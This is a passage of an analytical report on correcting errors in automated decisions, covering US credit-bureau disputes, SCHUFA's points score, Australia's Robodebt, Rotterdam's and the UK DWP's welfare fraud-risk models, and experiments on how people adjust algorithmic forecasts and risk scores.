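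The bureau has to delete any entry it can't verify, so Dana doesn't need to prove that she owes nothing. But she may have to dispute the error three times, because each bureau keeps its own file. Kiplinger's *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints* advises disputing an error with every bureau that lists it and contacting the lender as well.

### What 1,001 people found in their reports

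In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tested how often such disputes change a score. According to the FTC, 1,001 randomly selected consumers reviewed their reports from all three bureaus with a study associate, who helped them spot potential errors and encouraged them to dispute any that might affect their score. FICO rescored the reports with potential errors, and the researchers compared the reports from before and after the disputes.

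| Result | Share of participants | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially material error | 26% | 260 |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 21% | 210 |
| Had a different score as a result | 13% | 130 |
| Had errors that could mean worse terms for credit | 5% | 50 |

The first three figures come from Cento Law's *Highlights From FTC Recent Study On Credit Report Inaccuracy*, and the fourth comes from Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*. Public Citizen's *FTC issues study on accuracy of credit reports* quotes the FTC expressing a result consistent with the fourth figure in a different way. About 20% of the people who identified errors moved into a better risk tier, which made a cheaper car loan more likely, and 20% of the 26% who identified errors is about 5%.

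Of the people who found a potential error, about four in five got a report changed, but only half got a different score and one in five reached a better tier.

The credit reporting industry welcomed the study. Its statement, PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, called the number of errors and their effect on creditworthiness small, and cited a CFPB estimate that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers file a dispute. A lender with thousands of borrowers may tolerate a 5% error rate, but among 200 million people that rate would affect 10 million. The low dispute rate is also poor evidence of accuracy. When consumers had help checking their reports, 26% found something worth disputing, which suggests that many people with errors never notice them.

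The study's measure of error has a weakness too, because it depends on how disputes are resolved. The study counts a changed report when the bureau deletes a genuine debt because the lender missed the deadline, but not when the lender wrongly confirms a false debt. Participants also had little reason to dispute mistakes in their favour.

The FTC later went back to 121 participants who had at least one unresolved dispute, meaning that the bureau had disagreed with them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015) explains that the FTC checked, among other things, whether negative entries had returned after a bureau removed them. Most of the 121 still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong. Consumerist's *Getting It Right* reported that nearly 70% of the disputes were "still unresolved", in the sense that the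 bureaus had answered but the consumers didn't accept the answers. The FTC called these items only potential errors, so the follow-up doesn't show who was right.

### A complaint reduced to a code

Dana's dispute could go wrong as soon as she makes it. According to the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), from its lawsuit against Experian, Experian's website offered no option for a settled debt. Experian told people in her position to choose "Account paid in full", then converted this into code 106, which means only that the customer disputes the account's status or history. When disputes came by phone or post, Experian's agents used a code specifically for settlements.

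A clerk at the card company who receives code 106 will probably look up the account. If the company never recorded the settlement, the clerk will find $2,000 overdue and confirm the entry, because the clerk is checking it against the same record that caused the mistake.

A lender that checks a dispute only against its own records can still catch some errors. Suppose 100 borrowers dispute entries that are wrong. In 70 cases the lender's records are right and the mistake arose later, for example when the bureau put an account on the file of someone with a similar name. In the other 30 the lender's own records are wrong. The lender can correct the 70 but will confirm the 30. That may be why so many participants in the FTC's study got a report changed even though the CFPB later found the investigations cursory.

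Dana's settlement letter should fix the 30 if somebody reads it. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the lender's answer without review in the vast majority of disputes, even when the consumer had sent documents that contradicted it. Equifax generally required such documents to show a name, an address and a full account number, and in some cases the lender's letterhead, but it didn't tell consumers this. Its agents never looked at most of the documents people submitted online, which broke the company's own rules. Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying these findings.

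The CFPB alleges that Experian accepted even impossible answers from lenders, such as that a customer's overdue balance was larger than her total debt, or that she had first fallen behind a month after paying everything off. It also alleges that Experian sometimes altered such answers to make them look consistent, without asking the lender what was true. Gizmodo's *Experian Conducted Sham Investigations Into Errors in Its Credit Reports, CFPB Alleges* quotes a statement in which the company said it investigates every dispute thoroughly and goes beyond what the law requires.

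If a bureau works as the CFPB describes, Dana's right to dispute the entry is a token control whenever the card company's records are wrong, because the company whose records she is disputing decides the outcome of the investigation.

Equifax could afford to investigate disputes more carefully. Spending five minutes on each of its 765,000 monthly disputes would take about 64,000 hours a month, or some 400 full-time employees. At $50,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year. Equifax could also limit the work to disputes that come with documents or receive answers that make no sense. For bankruptcies, it could consult cheap public court records, which its policies did not tell agents to do. CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* gives the penalty as $15 million, for failings that went back to 2017. On these rough figures, Equifax was fined less for more than seven years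 of poor investigations than it would have spent on careful ones in a single year. The order also requires Equifax to comply with the law in future, which may matter more than the fine.

### Entries that return

A correction should carry over to every later score, but in credit reporting the error sometimes comes back.

Equifax normally hides a deleted entry but keeps a trace of it so that its software can recognise the same data if a lender sends it again. In some cases it erased the entry completely, leaving nothing to match new data against. Even when a trace remained, the software generally blocked only near-exact matches. Suppose the card company deletes the entry for Dana's $2,000 debt, then sells the debt to a collector by mistake. The collector reports it under its own name, and the bureau treats it as new. The CFPB alleges the same weakness at Experian, whose procedures stop only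 the original lender from restoring an entry.

The law requires whoever restores an entry to certify that it is accurate, and the bureau must tell the consumer within five business days. If the bureau doesn't recognise the old debt, neither will happen. Dana would have to notice the entry herself and dispute it again, and Equifax had no code for a restored entry. If she sent more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax would presume the later ones frivolous unless she added something new. That rule is meant for people who pester the bureau, but it also applies to people whose errors keep coming back.

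Some borrowers could not tell whether their disputes had succeeded. The CFPB describes letters from Equifax stating both that an entry was accurate and that Equifax had deleted it. Over 15 months, about 250,000 people received letters saying that an investigation was still under way when it had already finished.

### A wrong score from a correct file

For three weeks in 2022, Equifax sent lenders wrong scores because of a coding error. The company said the data in people's files had not changed. An applicant who read every line of her report would have found nothing to dispute. Allegheny's staff could compare a score with the original records, but a borrower who knows neither the formula nor what her score should be cannot check it that way.

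ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* reports that a proposed class-action settlement, which a judge provisionally approved in August 2026, may cover about 4 million people. Equifax denies wrongdoing and has said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores changed by 25 points or more. In *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, Manins (2026) reports that the consumers' lawyers call it by far the largest class-action settlement under the Act. Splitting the $100 million equally among 4 million people would give each person $25 before legal fees, whether they lost a mortgage or their score moved by two points.

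### Mass disputes

The bureaus' main defence is that many disputes and complaints aren't genuine. Credit repair companies charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. The CFPB now largely agrees with the bureaus. Credit reporting complaints rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than 5 million in 2025, and in June 2026 the agency blamed much of the rise on credit repair companies, social media influencers and AI tools that act for consumers.

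The rule on unverifiable entries gives people a motive to dispute genuine debts. Suppose a credit repair company disputes 1,000 of them and the lenders fail to answer 5% of the disputes in time. The bureaus then have to delete 50 of the debts, and those customers look safer than they are. Later lenders bear the losses and may pass them on to other borrowers. The bureaus therefore have good reason to suspect a thousand identical letters, and their demand for a full account number probably stops some forgeries.

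But automated checking is a poor solution to the problem. A bureau that forwards every dispute as a code and accepts whatever the lender replies gives Dana's settlement letter no more weight than a template from a credit repair company. It will reject false claims when the lender answers, but it will also reject true claims when the lender is wrong, and it will accept both kinds when the lender replies late.

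The complaint data don't show what share of consumers' claims about earlier disputes is false. About 90% of people who complain to the CFPB say they have already disputed the matter with the credit bureau. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases from 2024 to mid-2025 and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian usually confirmed more disputes than consumers reported. Some complainants no doubt claim disputes they never made, but false claims alone would hardly produce such different rates at three bureaus that serve much the same population. The bureaus' records or definitions must differ as well. The Equifax order supports this, since it found that staff had to piece together past disputes from several systems.

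### Fewer corrections after the regulator withdrew

The share of complaints that end in relief, usually a change to the report, has varied widely. For complaints from people who had already tried a dispute, the CFPB reported a fall from nearly 25% in 2019 to under 2% in 2021. The share later recovered. ProPublica then found another fall, in an investigation that Daily Kos reposted as *Credit bureaus are leaving more mistakes on frustrated consumers' reports*. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. By October 2025 TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before. Equifax, which had just accepted the CFPB's order, showed no similar decline.

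ProPublica links the fall to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, which froze investigations and tried to dismiss most of its staff. The contrast with Equifax makes this plausible. A surge of worthless complaints should have lowered relief rates at all three bureaus, but Equifax, the only one under a new order, roughly maintained its rate. With just three companies, the contrast could still be a coincidence.

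ProPublica interviewed Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by roughly 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She sent the bureaus documents, and the loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible, but the bureaus would not remove the debt for nearly a year.

The CFPB presents the same period as an improvement, because the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Both accounts can be right. Even if Experian had received all 5 million complaints, relief in less than 1% of them would be under 50,000 cases, so nearly all the relief must have come from Equifax and TransUnion. The CFPB also admits that companies had used different definitions of relief, which makes comparisons between bureaus less reliable than comparisons of one bureau over time. Relief also doesn't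 prove that a complaint was justified, since a bureau may find it easier to delete a true entry than to check it.

In 2026 the right to dispute an entry is unchanged, but the regulator, the CFPB, is doing less to enforce it. According to Goodwin's *Credit Reporting* (2026), the CFPB has dropped six enforcement cases in this field and kept the one against Experian. Rulings in that case have mainly been about whether the CFPB sued in time. In October 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the latest version of the complaint, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in July 2026, according to CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether Experian's investigations were reasonable.

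The CFPB has also tightened its complaint system. People who open an online account now have to verify an email address and a mobile number, and anyone complaining for somebody else must disclose the relationship. According to Mondaq's *The Bureau Moves To Clean Up A Complaint System*, consumers must first dispute an error with the credit bureau, and the CFPB may let bureaus return complaints unanswered from people who haven't. In Helhoski and VanderKnyff's *It Just Got Harder to Make a Financial Complaint (And Get Relief)*, Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center said the agency was deliberately creating barriers at the bureaus' request.

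Asking people to try the bureau first is reasonable and follows the order of steps in the Act. The danger is that the bureaus decide whether people have done so. Equifax and TransUnion already fail to confirm most of the earlier disputes that consumers report. If their records are incomplete, they could send back complaints from people who followed the rules, so it would help a borrower to keep proof of her first dispute.

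### Germany's SCHUFA and a score people can add up

US borrowers can read their credit files but usually can't recalculate their scores. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, announced a new score for 2026 that is meant to let people do both. The score ranges from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria, including past payment problems, the age of the oldest credit card and time at the current address. A free online account shows people how many points they got for each.

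Adding up points makes it easier to see how much a false entry matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer gets 50 points for her payment record because of somebody else's unpaid phone bill, and would get 250 with a clean one. If the bill affects no other criterion, deleting it will raise her score by exactly 200 points. A resident of Amsterdam could not work this out from the SHAP values there. Showing the sum would also help people notice a fault like Equifax's in 2022, because the points would no longer match the data or add up to the total.

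Like Mrs Bakker in Amsterdam, she still couldn't tell whether the weights are fair. She could see, for example, that a recent move lowers her score by 30 points, but not whether people who have just moved default more often.

To correct an entry, she relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the law under which the EU's highest court has ruled on SCHUFA's scores. It entitles her to get a free copy of her data and have errors corrected, normally within a month. She can also ask SCHUFA to restrict the use of a disputed entry while it checks the entry's accuracy. This is an advantage over the American procedure, in which a bureau may keep reporting the debt during its 30-day investigation, perhaps while the borrower is applying for a flat.

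SCHUFA doesn't know whether she paid her phone bill, just as Equifax doesn't know whether Dana settled her debt, so SCHUFA has to ask the phone company. If the company only looks at the record that produced the false entry, the German check will fail in the same way as the American one.

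## Benefit checks: Australia's online correction form and secret selection criteria elsewhere

In the United States, a credit bureau has to delete a disputed entry that it can't verify. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead put the burden of proof on people who had received social security benefits. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the income they had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the government treated the employer's figure as correct, and people had to disprove the resulting debt.

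Robodebt flagged cases where two sets of records disagreed, without using a statistical risk score. But it relied on citizens to correct its inputs even more than credit bureaus do, because usually no official looked at a case between the flag and the debt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how the scheme worked and what officials knew.

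### How a true income produced a false debt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only a total for the period in which she had worked, and employers could give that period as the whole financial year. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

Suppose a recipient named Tess earned A$2,000 a fortnight at a café for the first 13 fortnights of a financial year, or A$26,000 in total. She then lost her job and spent the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Under simplified rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each extra dollar.

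| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights at the café | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit that Tess received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The software calculates that the government overpaid Tess by 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. It can add a 10% penalty of A$585, for a total of A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income for the months she worked, but this doesn't cancel the error, because she received no benefit then.

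The A$26,000 was accurate, and only its timing was wrong. Averaging would have given the right result if the café had reported the exact dates of her job, but exact dates would not have been enough for a casual worker whose hours changed every week. Averaging could also hide a real overpayment. Under the same simplified rules, someone who earns A$200 every second fortnight without declaring it receives A$50 too much each time, but her average of A$100 is within the limit.

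### From the letter to the debt

The scheme went back about five years, so Tess's letter might arrive several years after she left the café. The department sent it to the postal address or online government account in its records, which she might no longer use. The letter told her to go online to confirm or explain the employer's figure. It gave no phone number for the team handling these cases. Staff had left it out to force people to respond online, and the department told its compliance officers to direct people online too.

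| What Tess does | Result |
|---|---|
| Doesn't receive the letter, or doesn't answer it | The software averages her income and raises a debt |
| Confirms that she earned A$26,000 | The software averages her income and raises a debt |
| Explains that she left after 13 fortnights, but can't supply details that the department accepts | The software averages her income and raises a debt |
| Supplies accepted details of her pay for each fortnight | No debt |

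People who answered honestly could therefore end up with a debt they did not owe. Those who confirmed the figure thought they were confirming their annual income, and they got no warning that the software would spread it over fortnights in which they had not worked.

Disproving the figure could require payslips that people no longer had. At least when the scheme began, the department's website said people needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some people did not want former employers to know they had been on benefits. The website, whose screens nobody had tested with users, also crashed at times and sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. If it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice.

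The debt notice didn't explain the calculation. The department deducted money from current recipients' benefits and asked former recipients to agree to a repayment plan. It could also send debt collectors or take a person's tax refund.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme, or 99,404, had debts based on averaged income. If 60% of the people in the scheme had also not made contact, the remaining 16 percentage points must have been people who did. On this rough estimate, about two in five of those who made contact still had their income averaged.

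### Moving the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax data was only a reason to look at a file. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve large overpayments. They read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, they used the department's legal powers to require payment details from the employer. Tess could only ask her former boss for them.

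The first stage of Robodebt covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Processing them at the old rate would have taken about 43 years. Once the online scheme was fully running, it sent 20,000 notices a week. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt, and the commission found that removing human checks was critical to those savings.

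Asking recipients for information was reasonable in itself. Tess knew when she had left the café and could have answered a question about dates in a minute. If she hadn't answered, or an officer had doubted her, the department could have asked the café. It was unfair to treat a missing answer as evidence of income, and to demand old records that the department was better placed to obtain.

Some recipients had been overpaid because irregular earnings were hard to declare correctly. The commission could not say how many of the recovered debts were large enough to cover the cost of collecting them. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, which further reduced the expected savings.

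### What officials knew, and how the form became a defence

The social services department was responsible for policy, and the human services department ran the payments. In late 2014, lawyers at social services warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, human services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would assess income as before.

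By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked social services about the legal advice from 2014. Senior officials replied that human services had since given recipients a chance to correct the tax data, and that this had resolved the concern. The commission found that this was untrue, because the chance to correct the data had been part of the plan from the start. It also found that the reply made no sense, because the law required evidence of what a person had earned in a fortnight, and failing to fill in a form was not such evidence. The Ombudsman nevertheless accepted that the debts were accurate on the available information, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

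Successful appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled several debts because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. The Department of Human Services complied with each order but kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, human services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. The correction fully protected her, but it also helped to preserve the rule that had harmed her. Staff overrides in Allegheny had also left the underlying fault in place, but in that case nobody yet knew what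 was causing the wrong scores.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging could not support a debt without further evidence. In November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. It settled a second case, Amato, in which the court declared that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt.

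### A$475 million in compensation

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Of this, A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. An earlier agreement provided A$112 million. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

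In September 2026, the government was preparing a law to exempt robodebt compensation from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the law, the compensation could have counted as income and reduced the benefits of people who had been assessed on income they never had. The payments were due before the end of the year. The class action's funder has gone to the appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

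### Rotterdam's hidden scores

Unlike Tess, who could see the figure that counted against her, welfare recipients in the Dutch city of Rotterdam could not see their fraud-risk scores. The city began scoring each of its roughly 30,000 recipients in 2017, using a model it had trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. It paused the model in 2021 after auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results.

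According to *This algorithm could ruin lives* (Burges, 2023), Rotterdam later gave the model and its training data to WIRED and Lighthouse Reports. The journalists built a version that let people enter their own details and watch the score change. A score closer to 1 means a higher estimated risk of fraud. Pepita Ceelie, whom the city had investigated in 2015 and 2021 without finding wrongdoing, tried it.

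| What Ceelie had entered so far | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so every input had an average value | 0.3483 |
| No plan for finding work | 0.4174 |
| Also 20 years in the same home | 0.3891 |
| Also living outside central Rotterdam | Above 0.4 |
| Also female instead of male | 0.5123 |
| Also her adult son, her divorce and other details | 0.643 |

As in the SHAP example, the steps might have had different sizes if they had been taken in another order. Nothing in the table is false, so Ceelie had nothing to correct. But she learned that the model raised her score for being a woman and for having a son who didn't live with her, which gave her reason to object to the model itself.

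Many of the 315 inputs were facts that a recipient could check, such as her age. Others were social workers' judgements of her appearance or how outgoing she was. A recipient who disagreed with such a judgement couldn't disprove it with a document. She could ask for a second opinion or add a comment to her file, but the comment wouldn't affect her risk score unless an official changed the input.

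People who don't know how the city selected them can also try to correct the wrong thing. A man whom Burges calls Oran asked for his scores and the data behind them. Five months later, he learned that he was in the riskiest 15% of recipients, partly because of his postcode, a history of depression and social workers' assessments. But he was investigated because city staff had chosen to investigate a group of single men, not because the algorithm had selected him. Correcting every input would therefore not have prevented the investigation.

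Annemarie de Rotte, director of the city's income department, said staff always assessed the people the model flagged and decided whether to stop their benefits. This protected recipients from losing money because of a score alone, but a score could still lead to an investigation. Ceelie had to explain a €150 birthday present from her brother, and her case stayed open for more than five months.

### Britain's Universal Credit trial

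Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is also leaving the decision to staff. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a machine-learning model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews check whether people on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, are receiving the right amount, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. The department says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

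According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister said in October 2026 that the department did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the report of the trial, because a model can select a claim for review and a member of staff can then refer it to investigators. A claimant who wants to know why she is under investigation would need to ask about both the selection and the referral.

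Claimants have to supply evidence for a review. *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, by the benefits advice charity CPAG, reports that the department says it helps them do this and recovers any overpayments. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review, and they expect the scheme to reach millions in the coming years. The department credits the reviews with saving £1.7 billion. But researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab in York found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so about four in five people reviewed were being paid correctly.

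Repeated reviews are worse than a single one. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a claimant whom the Department for Work and Pensions kept reviewing although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. There is no evidence that the new model selected her. But if an outdated entry in a claimant's record kept triggering reviews, the claimant would have to know about the entry to stop them, because passing each review would not necessarily remove it.

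It is also hard to know how independent the staff will be. An older DWP model flagged risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. Staff rejected about 7,000 of the flagged requests, which saved less than £5 million in three years, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Working out how often staff disagreed with the model would also require the number of flagged requests they approved. PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that the department had not made clear how many requests an algorithm had reviewed.

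### Which inputs an agency can disclose

Agencies keep criteria secret because people could game them, as a dishonest landlord might in Amsterdam. Suppose a model flags claimants whose declared rent rises within three months of their first payment. A fraudster who knew this would wait until the fourth month, but the model would still flag an honest tenant whose landlord raised the rent early. Publishing the criterion would make the model catch less fraud while flagging just as many honest people.

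The argument is much weaker for things that claimants can't easily change. Ceelie could not have changed the fact that she had divorced and had a son to get a lower score. Keeping such inputs secret does little to prevent fraud, but makes it harder for people to find out that the agency uses them and to object.

Even where gaming is a real risk, an agency can disclose facts without revealing the weights. It has several options.

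| What the agency shows | What an honest claimant can do | What a fraudster can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The factual records it holds about her | Correct false entries | What the agency has and hasn't found out about him |
| The particular facts the model uses | Concentrate on the entries that matter | Which facts are worth falsifying |
| The weights as well | Work out what a correction would change | Which lie would lower his score the most |

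Showing claimants their factual records reveals the least about the model, but it carries some risk. A fraudster who sees that his second bank account isn't listed will know the agency hasn't found it. The agency may also have to withhold a neighbour's tip-off. These are reasons to hide particular entries, but not to hide an honest claimant's recorded rent or address from her.

Amnesty International would go further. Its Dutch policy adviser, Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva, told Burges that people should learn whether an algorithm had led to their investigation, what data it was trained on and what the selection criteria were. This would help someone like Oran, who could have corrected his file and still been selected.

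The DWP already discloses some criteria. Under a new power it first used in October 2026, banks must flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or too long a stay abroad. DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* names both criteria and says that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". A claimant whose bank has wrongly recorded a stay abroad therefore knows what she may need to correct. The example is of limited use, however, because both criteria come from benefit rules that claimants need to know anyway, whereas a model can also use patterns that no rule forbids.

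Robodebt exposes a gap in the proposal to show people the facts but not the weights. Tess could see the A$26,000, and it was correct. To find the error, she would have needed to see that the software had turned it into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job. Agencies should therefore show people their data in the form the calculation uses. For a model like Rotterdam's, this might mean telling a claimant that the model counts her as having moved three times in two years. She could then point out that one move was only a correction to her address, without needing to know how many points each move adds.

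A claimant can't tell from her own data whether the model treats women or disabled people unfairly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends opening the business rules and algorithms of automated government decisions to independent experts. Those experts could examine the weights under a duty of confidentiality while claimants check the facts, although the recommendation does not mention such a duty. An agency also has less reason to withhold the weights of a model it no longer uses, unless the next one will be similar.

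De Rotte told Burges that Rotterdam avoided the problem for a time by choosing people at random. Nobody can game a random draw, and a false entry can't get anyone selected. But if a model finds errors better than chance, a random draw means investigating more honest people for every error found. Rotterdam's auditors criticised the city for not checking whether its algorithms did better than the human methods they had replaced.

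## Experiments on what a control does to the people who use it

Experimenters can test the effect of letting people change a score by allowing some to do it and not others. None of the agencies described so far did this with their officials, so their records can't show that effect. Experiments have found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can alter its results, even slightly. Whether this leads to better decisions depends largely on how good the model is compared with the people using it.

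### A forecasting model that people could adjust

People lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts often preferred a human, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. Most participants who knew nothing about the algorithm's performance were willing to use it.

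The same three researchers then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. Participants had nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

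Most participants had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own. For some, choosing the model meant using its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits.

| Experiment | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% | None |
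| Laboratory | Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Online | None | 47% | None |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

Cutting the limit on adjustments from 10 percentiles to 2 did not detectably change how many people chose the model. In both experiments, the groups that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the group that could not. This was because fewer of them relied on their own guesses, which were usually worse than the model's, and not because they were better at forecasting.

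This helps an organisation that wants its staff to use a sound model, but it also means that an almost useless control can make people more willing to use a model. Suppose the lender in the earlier example lets officials move a score by at most two percentage points. An official who knows that the default on an applicant's record is false can lower her score only from 18.2% to 16.2%, still well above the 10% threshold. The official might be more willing to work with the model, but the applicant would still not get her loan.

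People also prefer an adjustable forecast when it comes from another person rather than an algorithm. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others another person's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the other person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%.

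*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports a successful replication by other researchers. They also let some participants influence the algorithm's design instead of its results, which reduced aversion much less. Because these participants helped shape an algorithm, the finding doesn't show how citizens would react to being able to correct their own records.

Students and online workers may not behave like officials. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result, according to a summary that Collins quotes in *Algorithm aversion*.

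### Catalonia's prison-risk tool, tested on 609 people

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi for more than 15 years to help decide on inmates' conditions and alternatives to prison. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), the tool sorts inmates into low, medium and high risk, and staff are supposed to assess each inmate every six months.

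Between December 2020 and July 2021, researchers tested a machine-learning version of the tool on 541 crowd workers and 68 specialists. The specialists were students and practitioners of data science, criminology students, and professionals recruited through Catalonia's justice department. Each participant read 23 items of information about each of 11 fictional prisoners, created by mixing details from similar real cases. After estimating each prisoner's risk of committing a new violent crime within two years, most participants saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own, but a control group never saw it.

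Crowd workers revised their estimate in about 26% of cases, specialists in justice and criminology in 37%, and data scientists in 13%. The revisions generally moved towards the algorithm's estimate. As participants worked through the cases, even their first estimates tended to come closer to the algorithm's. In later discussions, data scientists said that when they disagreed with the algorithm, they had moved their estimate halfway to the algorithm's. Justice specialists sometimes did the same, but kept their own estimate when they felt sure of it.

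The table gives the AUC (how often a reoffender ranked above a non-reoffender). It leaves out the first and third rounds of crowd workers. The first round judged a slightly different set of cases.

| Who made the estimate | Before seeing the algorithm's estimate | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers shown a probability | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Crowd workers shown a risk relative to other prisoners | 0.61 | 0.62 |
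| All specialists | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Control group of crowd workers | 0.65 | Never saw it |
| The algorithm alone | | 0.75 |

The first row suggests a large improvement, but the control group did nearly as well without help. The researchers suspect that people who expected a second attempt put less effort into the first. If so, comparing each person's two estimates exaggerates the benefit. The comparison with the control group is also uncertain, because that group had only 17 members in that round and few of the differences between people with and without the algorithm's help were statistically significant.

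The small number of cases is another problem. Three of the 11 prisoners had reoffended and eight had not, which gives only 24 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender to compare. Ranking one more pair correctly raises a participant's AUC by about 0.04, so the 0.04 gap between the specialists and the algorithm is one pair on average. The results are consistent with a score helping people somewhat, but they can't show whether specialists with the score would do better or worse than the score alone across a whole prison system.

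Participants' estimates generally improved after they saw the algorithm's estimate, but their confidence stayed essentially the same. Most of the groups that saw it ended up wanting less automation than they had wanted at the start. An agency that had asked participants only how they felt might have concluded that the tool had failed.

Some professionals who used the real RisCanvi said they sometimes balanced a high answer on one item with a low answer on another until the final score matched their own view of the prisoner. This has the same effect as adjusting the score, but the file shows only the answers and the score calculated from them. Polish counsellors could have influenced jobseekers' profiles in the same way.

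### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Many organisations expect human reviewers to catch discrimination by an algorithm. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this expectation with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

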